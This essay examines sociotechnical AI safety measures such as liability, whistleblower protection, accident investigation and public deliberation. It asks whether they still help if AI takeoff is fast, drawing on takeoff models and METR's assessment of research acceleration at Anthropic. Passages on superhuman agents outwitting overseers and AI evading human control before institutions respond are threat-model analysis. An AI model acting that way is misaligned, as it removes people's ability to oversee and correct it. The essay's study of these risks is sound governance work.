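# Takeoff Speed and the Value of Sociotechnical AI Safety

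## What is sociotechnical AI safety, and why might it depend on the speed of AI progress?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through bad medical advice today or through loss of human control over some future system. Much of the field is technical AI safety, which covers how engineers train, test, monitor and interpret a model and secure it against theft. Sociotechnical AI safety treats an AI system as one part of a larger system of people, organisations, rules and incentives, and tries to reduce risk by changing those as well as the model. A sociotechnical researcher might ask who inside a company has the power to stop a release, or who pays when an AI agent empties a customer's bank account.

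*Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) traces the word "sociotechnical" to studies of labour in coal mines, beginning with a 1951 paper by Trist and Bamforth. In its account, the word carries the idea that machines and the social side of work have to fit each other. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) applied that idea to AI in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They argue that checks on a model's data, architecture and sampling (how it picks its next word) matter but cannot establish whether a system is safe, because people and machines together determine what the system does. Their evaluations therefore also cover what happens when people use the model, and its effects on society.

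The first International AI Safety Report, a large expert survey of the evidence, defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises this definition for focusing on what the model emits, and points out that the report's glossary counts user interfaces and content filters as parts of a system but leaves out the user.

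The best-known case for the sociotechnical approach is *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in the journal *Science* by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. At the time, the British government was putting £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and companies that advertised their spending on AI safety were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and concluded that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. This is a strong claim because the potential dangers include those from machines far more capable than those of 2023, so the approach must still be useful when such machines arrive.

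At a Stanford meeting in November 2023, Lazar called for combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power, rather than replacing technical work (Valenzuela and Harding 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a practical reason for combining them. A failed safety test protects nobody if someone in charge decides to ship the product anyway and points to a long list of passing results from other tests.

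In a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger gave an economic reason too. He described existential safety (the avoidance of human extinction) as a common good, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Suppose a system would earn its owner a billion dollars but carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is about 8,000 deaths, and the owner would bear almost none of that harm. Krueger also doubts that alignment, the technical project of making AI do what someone wants, would be enough even if it succeeded. Systems that obey their developers could greatly concentrate power, and systems that obey every user could produce something close to anarchy. But he allowed that people may manage to adapt their norms if the change comes smoothly enough, so speed matters even to an advocate of the approach.

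### Four measures and the people who carry them out

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen research proposals, which came mostly from conversations at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Several are plainly technical, such as better interpretability, so the line between technical and sociotechnical safety is not sharp. Four of the others depend on people and institutions outside the model.

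Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes damage. Legislators write these rules and courts apply them, and companies have a reason to take care beforehand because they may have to pay. Proving what caused a harm is particularly difficult, so Curtis and colleagues suggest audit logs, watermarks, and changes to the law on burden of proof. They also distinguish standards that a developer must meet in advance from policies for monitoring unforeseen effects.

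Whistleblower support relies on employees to report dangers. Companies build advanced models behind non-disclosure agreements and largely regulate themselves through internal standards, so an employee who sees something dangerous may have no illegal act to report. Curtis and colleagues therefore propose protecting disclosures about harms that experts recognise as serious, even before any law forbids them. They also propose a legal defence fund, advice on information security, and contacts with regulators and journalists. Employees can only report the danger, and somebody with authority still has to respond.

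The study of accidents depends on investigators, and on the engineers and standards bodies who take up their findings. The agenda borrows from safety engineering, especially Nancy Leveson's accident model, which considers not only broken parts but also harmful relationships between parts that have no obvious flaw on their own. For example, a recommender system can shift its users' tastes and then learn from the shifted tastes. Curtis and colleagues hope for lessons like those that followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but they warn that a failure can be hard to investigate if nobody set up enough monitoring beforehand.

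Public deliberation relies on citizens to reach conclusions and on a company or government to follow them. In one experiment presented at the Stanford workshop, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a language model and to propose their own. The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias. Curtis and colleagues worry about "democracy washing", in which a company consults the public but keeps all the power.

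Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT gave the Stanford workshop an argument for treating consultation as safety work, which he had developed with Simon Zhuang. If a person cares about several independent features of the world and a machine optimises only some of them, then under mild assumptions the machine ends up draining value from the features it ignores to raise the ones it measures. The outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person. If each feature instead represents a different person's interests, anyone the designers left out ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. Participants objected that the proof needs the features to be independent, which they may not be in real systems. If the result does carry over, a more powerful optimiser would presumably reach the bad outcome sooner.

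### Superhuman agents and takeoff

A superhuman agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and outperforms the best humans at most of the tasks involved. If told to increase a firm's revenue, it would plan the strategy, write the software and negotiate the contracts better than the firm's specialists.

Agents like this strain sociotechnical methods in a way that ordinary products do not. At Stanford, Shalaleh Rismani of the research institute Mila presented a hazard analysis method from safety engineering. It starts with the losses people want to avoid, maps who controls what, and looks for control actions that could lead to those losses. The method assumes that people have some control of the system and already know which losses they care about. Rismani thought a security framework usually suits intentional harm better. An agent that outwits its overseers to pursue its own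 goal would undermine the assumption of control, and its behaviour would look much more like an attack than a malfunction.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The Global Priorities Project calls a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Nick Bostrom's scheme, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, instead calls a takeoff of months or years "moderate". The length of a takeoff matters for institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the challenges of a very rapid transition to arrive on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for, with no room for "slow trial and error". Krueger similarly compared the milliseconds in which an AI system can act with the weeks an organisation takes to discuss results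 and reach a decision.

### The argument from speed

The objection to sociotechnical safety that follows from all this is simple enough to write as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sociotechnical measures protect people through institutions that notice harm, deliberate about it and adjust.
2. Each round of noticing, deliberating and adjusting takes years.
3. In a fast takeoff, AI passes far beyond human ability within months.
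4. So, in a fast takeoff, such measures come too late against superhuman agents.

The essay *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* reports the suggestion that a fast enough transition would leave governments, companies and individuals no time to respond, so the case for governance would hold only for those who expect a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post that reconstructs OpenAI's strategy, notes that regulation is often reactive and that governments need time to draft, approve and implement it. Law and oversight tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which scholars of technology law call the pacing problem.

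Institutions also can't start sooner without risk. The law firm Wiggin, in its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers either act early on thin evidence, and perhaps hold back useful innovation, or wait for good evidence and intervene too late. A faster takeoff makes intervening too late more harmful.

### Takeoff speed as a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Sabien's *Double Crux* gives the example of someone who favours school dress codes because they reduce distraction and make wealth differences less visible. Clear evidence that dress codes do neither might change that person's mind, or it might show that the person had other reasons all along.

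For anyone who accepts the argument from speed, the value of sociotechnical work depends heavily on how long the takeoff lasts. Consider a foundation with money for ten salaries. A director who accepts the argument and expects a takeoff of months would hire ten people for technical work, such as monitoring and security. If new evidence convinced her that the takeoff would last a decade, she would move some of those posts to liability law and accident investigation. If she refused to move any, her preference for technical work must rest on something other than speed, perhaps a doubt that governments regulate well. She would also care a great deal about forecasts of takeoff speed and anything that could change it. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended an early arrival of powerful AI partly by arguing that it would slow the takeoff and leave more time to adapt. One reader of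 the post on OpenAI's strategy replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, which no company can choose.

A director who rejects the argument would hire lawyers and accident investigators whether she expected a fast or a slow takeoff. If she expected a fast one, she might change their tasks, such as by having them finish a standard now instead of studying cases as they come in.

The argument fails if any of its three premises is false. The first, that these measures work by noticing harm and then adjusting, would be wrong, or at least too narrow, if much of their protection came from rules and practices already in force when the takeoff began. *Three possibilities* takes roughly this view and emphasizes work done before takeoff, namely monitoring of computing power, better security at AI companies, and norms of care in development. It also concedes that most governance efforts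 matter mainly if takeoff is slow or alignment is fairly easy, and that some could do harm in other cases. The second premise, that each round of noticing and adjusting takes years, would be false if institutions could complete a round in weeks. The third is close to true by definition, since a takeoff that lasts a decade is not a fast one, but the underlying assumption that the actual takeoff will be fast may be false.

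Refuting the argument would not show that sociotechnical measures work against superhuman agents, because some objections to them have nothing to do with time. For example, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents with "superhuman speed, scale, and smarts" might obey all existing law and still do a great deal of damage, because legislators wrote it for humans and human organisations.

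## Does smooth progress give institutions more time than sudden progress?

A "slow" takeoff may mean one that lasts for many years or one in which AI passes through every intermediate level of ability, and neither implies the other. Suppose an AI that matches human experts takes 3 × 10^33 calculations to train, and an AI far beyond them takes 10^34. A company that triples the size of its training runs every year would get from one to the other in little more than a year without skipping any level in between, so the takeoff would be continuous but short. A takeoff could also last twenty years and still include a leap, for example if someone found a much better training method halfway through.

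Smooth progress gives institutions warning, because people can study weaker versions of a danger before the full version appears. Institutions also need enough calendar time to act on that warning.

### How Bostrom, Christiano and Cotra measure a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by the calendar time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. A blogger's chapter notes, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote Bostrom's remark that in the fast case "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." People would then have to rely on what they had already prepared. One weakness of the scheme is its vague endpoint, because a takeoff that ends when a machine outdoes any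 individual person is shorter than one that ends when it far outdoes all of humanity combined.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead measured takeoff speed by growth in world output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it doubled in any single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring growth at about six times the usual rate of roughly 3%.

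Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the world. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception. His test is about continuity, not the length of the whole transition, because it depends on what happens before the most powerful systems arrive.

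Christiano's test can also misclassify a smooth takeoff as fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI may have little effect on the whole economy until shortly before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and its output doubles every six months, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total output grows by about 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. The first twelve months in which output doubles begin late in the third year, and over the four years before that it has grown by only about two-thirds. The test would therefore count this takeoff as fast, although AI output grew at a steady rate throughout. The example crudely assumes that AI output simply adds to the rest, but it shows why a government shouldn't wait for growth figures to rise before acting. AI could also become capable of evading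 human control before those figures change much.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suggests a more physical measure in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She starts from the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved hardware, batteries, robots, spacecraft and similar technology over roughly the last twenty years. She then supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work on these technologies in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would make in each calendar year.

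On the classic fast view, AI that fully automates AI research makes itself vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Then inventions that would have taken humans centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can speed itself up this much only after it has also automated the physical side of its own production, so people would see physical changes before AI fully automated science. The world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or just keep it from stagnating.

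Her measure is the most useful of these for an institution because it shows how much technology changes while a rule is being written. If technology advances ten years in each calendar year and a rule takes three years to write, the rule is thirty years out of date when it takes effect, as if a regulator in 2026 introduced a rule for the mobile phones of 1996.

### What an institution gets from each kind of takeoff

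Whether a takeoff is long or short depends on the institutional lag, the time an institution needs to respond. A two-year takeoff is short for a standards body that needs three years to agree on a text, but long for a security team that can change a practice overnight. In the table below, a long takeoff lasts several times the institutional lag, and a short one ends within roughly one lag.

| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
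|---|---|---|
| **Long** | Weaker versions of the danger appear, and there is time to write a rule, see how it works and revise it. | There is time to build general capacity, such as trained inspectors and powers to stop a release, but the evidence at hand may describe the wrong danger. |
| **Short** | Weaker versions appear, but new rules based on them come too late. Institutions can use the warning only to trigger measures they have already prepared. | There is neither useful warning nor time. Only rules and practices already in force can help. |

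Most of the familiar tools of sociotechnical safety, such as accident investigation and liability cases, are suited to a long, continuous takeoff. The argument from speed assumes a short takeoff, and in that case continuity still matters a good deal. A company that has agreed to halt training when a model passes some threshold needs warning before a model reaches it, so a continuous takeoff helps even if it is short. In a sudden takeoff, a model could pass the threshold before anyone ran the test. Forethought makes a related argument that people can improve slow-moving institutions only before the intelligence explosion, its term for a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress.

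### How far AI gets while a rule is on its way

Even if progress is continuous, AI capability can grow a lot before institutions respond. The institutional lag is the time between the appearance of a new risk and the start of a rule or practice that addresses it. Dividing this lag by the time capability takes to double gives the number of doublings before the rule takes effect. Suppose the lag is three years and capability is measured by, for example, the length of task an AI agent can complete. If capability doubles every year, the rule will apply to systems eight times as capable as those that prompted it. If it doubles every four months, there will be nine doublings and the systems will be 512 times as capable.

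Each doubling could also come sooner than the one before. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's equation for this, in which the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with a given effort. Once AI systems do much of the research, every improvement adds to the effort. Doublings then take less time if the effort grows faster than the difficulty, but take longer and stretch out the takeoff if the difficulty grows faster.

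Suppose each doubling takes a fraction k of the time of the one before. The doublings then take T, kT, k²T and so on. If k is less than 1, these times add up to a finite total:

T + kT + k²T + … = T/(1 − k)

With T of 4 months and k of 0.8, the doublings take 4 months, 3.2 months, 2.56 months and so on, and all finish within 20 months. Capability never jumps, but the takeoff could still finish before a legislature passed a major law, which often takes years.

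The next table shows, for three rates of progress, how many times more capable AI becomes on the chosen metric while an institution brings a measure into force.

| Institutional lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 0.8 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 17 times |
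| 36 months | 8 times | 512 times | The series has ended |

Whether progress is accelerating makes little difference to an institution that acts within three months. An institution that takes a year faces a gap about twice as large if progress is accelerating, and for one that takes three years, acceleration mostly determines the size of the gap.

The accelerating series also looks mild for the first half of its 20 months. In those ten months, AI capability doubles about three times, to roughly nine times its starting level. All the remaining doublings happen in the last ten. Officials who spent the first half gathering evidence would have a good record of modest progress, but it would be a poor guide to the second half.

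Real progress can't double infinitely often, so physical limits would end the series earlier. If they stopped it after ten doublings, the takeoff would be over in about 18 months and AI would be about a thousand times as capable. But *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, or 66 to 100 doublings, before it reached physical limits.

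Other limits would restrict the pace of progress rather than the final level of capability. Experiments and training runs take time, so perhaps no doubling could take less than a month. The doublings would then continue past month 20, but capability would still have doubled about eleven times by that point, making AI roughly 2,000 times as capable.

The result is very sensitive to k. The series lasts up to 40 months if k is 0.9 and up to 8 months if k is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value of k, and even T is hard to estimate, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. There is some sign of acceleration. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) covers an independent analysis that found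 Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

It is also unclear what a doubling means for safety, since a system that completes tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Some rules also stay useful as systems improve. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, applies to a strong model as easily as to a weak one. A limit on a named type of system or a list of approved tests would probably become outdated much faster.

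The lag L could also shrink if officials used AI to draft rules and examine evidence. L/T would stay the same if L fell by the same factor as the doubling time T, but parts of the lag, such as elections, court hearings and consultation periods, exist to give people time to think.

### Progress that is smooth inside a company can look sudden outside

Most institutions can watch only public products, though the arithmetic so far has assumed that they can watch capability rise. Suppose a company's best internal model improves smoothly, doubling in capability every four months regardless of when the company releases models. If the company releases a new model every two months, each one is about 1.4 times as capable as the last. If it releases one a year, each is 8 times as capable. If it releases nothing for eighteen months, the public sees no progress and then a model about 23 times as capable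 as the previous one.

In early 2026 the gap between internal and public models was modest. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which examines how European law treats AI that companies use in-house, cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that the internal frontier was on average about two months ahead of the public one. But in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up, and he expects the gap in time to grow too. With a two-month lead, the internal model is about 1.4 times as capable as the public one if capability doubles every four months, and four times as capable if it doubles every month.

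Patel argues for a growing lead on the grounds that preparing a model for release slows down work on its successor. The company has to build safeguards against misuse, arrange secure deployment with cloud providers, handle legal questions, and train the model for everyday jobs such as designing slides. He also thinks a company might hold back models that replace workers because it fears a public or government reaction, and might expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current systems.

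In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half thought companies would keep them internal, and 20% thought companies would release them. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from new capabilities, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. One suggested that a company could keep the full model and sell cheaper models trained from it.

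By late 2026, the gap between AI companies' internal and public models was hard to miss. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. A mathematician at Anthropic also presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof relied on an unreleased Claude model, which people with access only to Anthropic's public models could not have tested beforehand.

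Early access can also speed up the company itself. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on using the model Astra before its general release. Sottiaux wrote that his team's productivity jumped so much that it brought some of its plans forward by six months.

Companies that use their best models to build the next ones also decide in private how fast public AI will improve. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) therefore describes internal use as "upstream" of public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives an example of how much this could speed up progress. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI researchers raise that to nine times, a year's worth of the old progress takes six months. Outsiders can notice progress in public models by using them, but they can't use internal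 ones.

Outside inspectors can close part of the gap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies release models, so in principle it could record a smooth rise that the public can't see. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A regulator reading that version would know METR's conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

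A continuous takeoff can therefore still be sudden for the institutions that are supposed to respond to it. This is most likely in a software-only takeoff, which happens mostly inside AI companies and leaves few traces in factories or trade statistics.

### Is a slow takeoff safer?

Many people consider slow takeoff safer than fast takeoff. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom argued that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have enough time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem. This is plausible for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, because institutions could go through many rounds of trial and error in that time.

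Later writers used "slow" for much shorter takeoffs. Cotra's slow takeoff transforms the world within years. A four-year doubling followed almost immediately by a one-year doubling could satisfy Christiano's test. Bostrom would have called both moderate, so his reassurance about slow takeoff doesn't apply to them.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. If a government starts work on a law when AI can do 20% of jobs and the law takes three years, it comes into force about when AI can do every job. The government then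 has at most a year to correct the law before superhuman systems arrive.

Smooth progress might even make the takeoff end sooner, as Raemon argues in the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. If progress is smooth, companies start using AI to develop better AI early on, and each generation helps build the next, whereas if progress is sharp, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon therefore weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster on average in calendar time, and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will assume they have longer than they do. This is only a tendency, and a takeoff with a sudden leap late in the process could still finish first.

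Estimates of takeoff length also depend on which milestone people count from. Cotra notes that people who expect human-level AI soonest are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which makes their takeoffs look longer. If one forecaster counts from a good automated programmer and another from a system that can do any intellectual job, they could expect the same events but report takeoffs of six years and one year. An official who planned around the six-year figure would gain no extra time with the more dangerous systems.

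A gradual takeoff keeps some advantages even if it lasts only a few years. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to recognise a fault they have seen in a weaker system, and outsiders have a chance to step in when a project is visibly becoming dangerous. A gradual takeoff could also leave power less concentrated. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a software-driven explosion would by default concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also needs AI to automate chip production and the rest of industry would start more gradually and spread across many countries and industries. The second kind could still become very fast later, but it would depend on factories, ports and power grids, which governments already inspect and regulate.

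## How fast is AI progress now, and how much faster could it get?

The last section used invented doubling times. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which is the most detailed evidence so far on the real pace of progress.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and put in the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team neither asked for nor received a chance to try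 the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

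The main public evidence is a composite score. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which also covers its internal models. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

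The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The unreleased models affected the result. The scores of the newer internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

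METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still mostly helps human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

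Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

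Anthropic's figures agree fairly well with METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version of that document gave a central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The agreement is only modest support for the estimates, since both rely on the same company's data.

METR's range matters a lot to slow institutions. Suppose AI capability, on some measure, doubled every year before the acceleration. If progress is now 1.3 times as fast, a rule that takes three years will apply to systems about 15 times as capable as those that prompted it. At twice the old pace, the systems will be 64 times as capable, and at three times the old pace, 512 times. If an institution acts within three months, capability will grow by a factor of only 1.25 to 1.7 over the same range of speeds.

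### Why twice the progress takes far more than twice the research

AI speeds up its own development through a loop. A company uses its AI for part of its research, such as writing code for experiments and analysing results. That research produces better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. The company uses the algorithms to train a better model, which then does a larger share of the next round of research. If this loop became strong enough to drive AI far beyond human ability on a roughly fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software-only takeoff.

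A doubling of overall progress means the AI part of the loop is already strong. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why with a simple model. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

In Cotra's model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. AI researchers improve only the algorithms. Suppose each input supplied one unit of progress a year in the past. Doubling the total means going from two units to four. If compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, so algorithmic progress must triple. If algorithms instead supplied two-thirds of past progress, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

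Algorithmic progress also needs two inputs, since researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which in economists' standard formula means

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithmic progress. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes about four to nine times the labour.

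Even that would only start the faster pace, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster and need ever more labour to sustain it. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the necessary gain is now about tenfold. She compares it to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day outside, and thinks the company probably could not have matched this by hiring any number of people, since people in large teams get in each other's way. By her reading, Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

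Her result is only as reliable as the factor of 2 it starts from. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would take about 3.2 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 would take 25 times. The possible values in METR's report are therefore consistent with AI being anything from a very useful tool to something close to a replacement for the research staff.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

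Even a strong feedback loop may not keep getting stronger. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a scenario in which AI has automated all research on AI software. They defined r as the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, better software speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder, so progress accelerates even without new chips. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the gains from better software, and progress slows.

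Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links:

1. A more capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments.
3. More research effort makes AI more capable.

The strength of the first link, a, is the number of times labour doubles when capability doubles. The strength of the second, b, is the number of times total effort doubles when labour doubles, and it is below 1 if experiments have to wait for chips. The strength of the third is Eth and Davidson's r.

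To double capability once more, a company needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last doubling took, because the easy ideas have gone. Its AI now does research 2^(ab) times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes k times as long as the one before, where

k = 2^(1/r − ab)

This is the same k that determined the length of the takeoff in the last section. When a × b × r is greater than 1, k is below 1 and progress accelerates. In the table below, the first doubling takes four months and r is 1.2 throughout. The numbers are only examples.

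| Labour gained (a) | Share of it that becomes research effort (b) | k | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | All doublings finish within about 37 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.26 | Progress fades, and the fifth doubling takes 10 months |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | All doublings finish within about 16 months |

In the second row, the loop would accelerate if chips were not scarce, but the shortage makes it fade. In the third, chips are just as scarce, but each improvement in AI adds so much extra labour that the loop accelerates anyway. No one has measured a, b or r well enough to tell which row is closest to the truth.

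Davidson thinks METR's findings are most informative about the first link. A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful research labour, so he raised his estimate of a. He raised his estimate of the second link somewhat and that of the third only a little. He now expects AI to automate its own research much sooner than he did before, but he thinks there is moderate evidence that a self-accelerating explosion would follow, and says it may or may not happen. Even if the loop then fades, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't believe society can cope with that.

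### Chips, surveys and other reasons for doubt

The most common reason to expect the loop to fade is a shortage of chips. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher one day to set up and three days to run. If AI cut the set-up time to nothing, the researcher would still wait three days for each experiment, and would finish only a third more of them in a month. Cotra's formula has no such limit. Under it, a hundredfold gain in labour would always bring ten times the algorithmic progress. The true effect probably lies between the two, since researchers with more time can also design smaller or better experiments.

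Davidson argues that the doubling METR found already rules out the strongest versions of this objection, which he has seen economists endorse. Progress rose when labour sped up, even though computing power did not speed up with it. But a shortage of computing power could easily begin to matter later, which he always thought more plausible. Some algorithms may also prove useful only in larger training runs, in which case a company that could not do those runs would not discover them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be valuable evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

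A more difficult objection concerns the 80% figure. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also use chips to run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for this.

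Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI acceleration, in which software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If research compute stayed on its old trend, a 2.5-fold rise in software progress would take about 5.3 times the labour. If research compute also rose to 2.5 times its trend, it would take only 2.5 times the labour. AI may still have been the original cause of the speedup, because it gave Anthropic a reason to buy or reassign the extra chips. But a feedback loop that needs more chips at each step can't keep accelerating with a fixed number of them, so Tadepalli's argument makes a software-only takeoff less likely, even if progress today is as fast as METR estimates.

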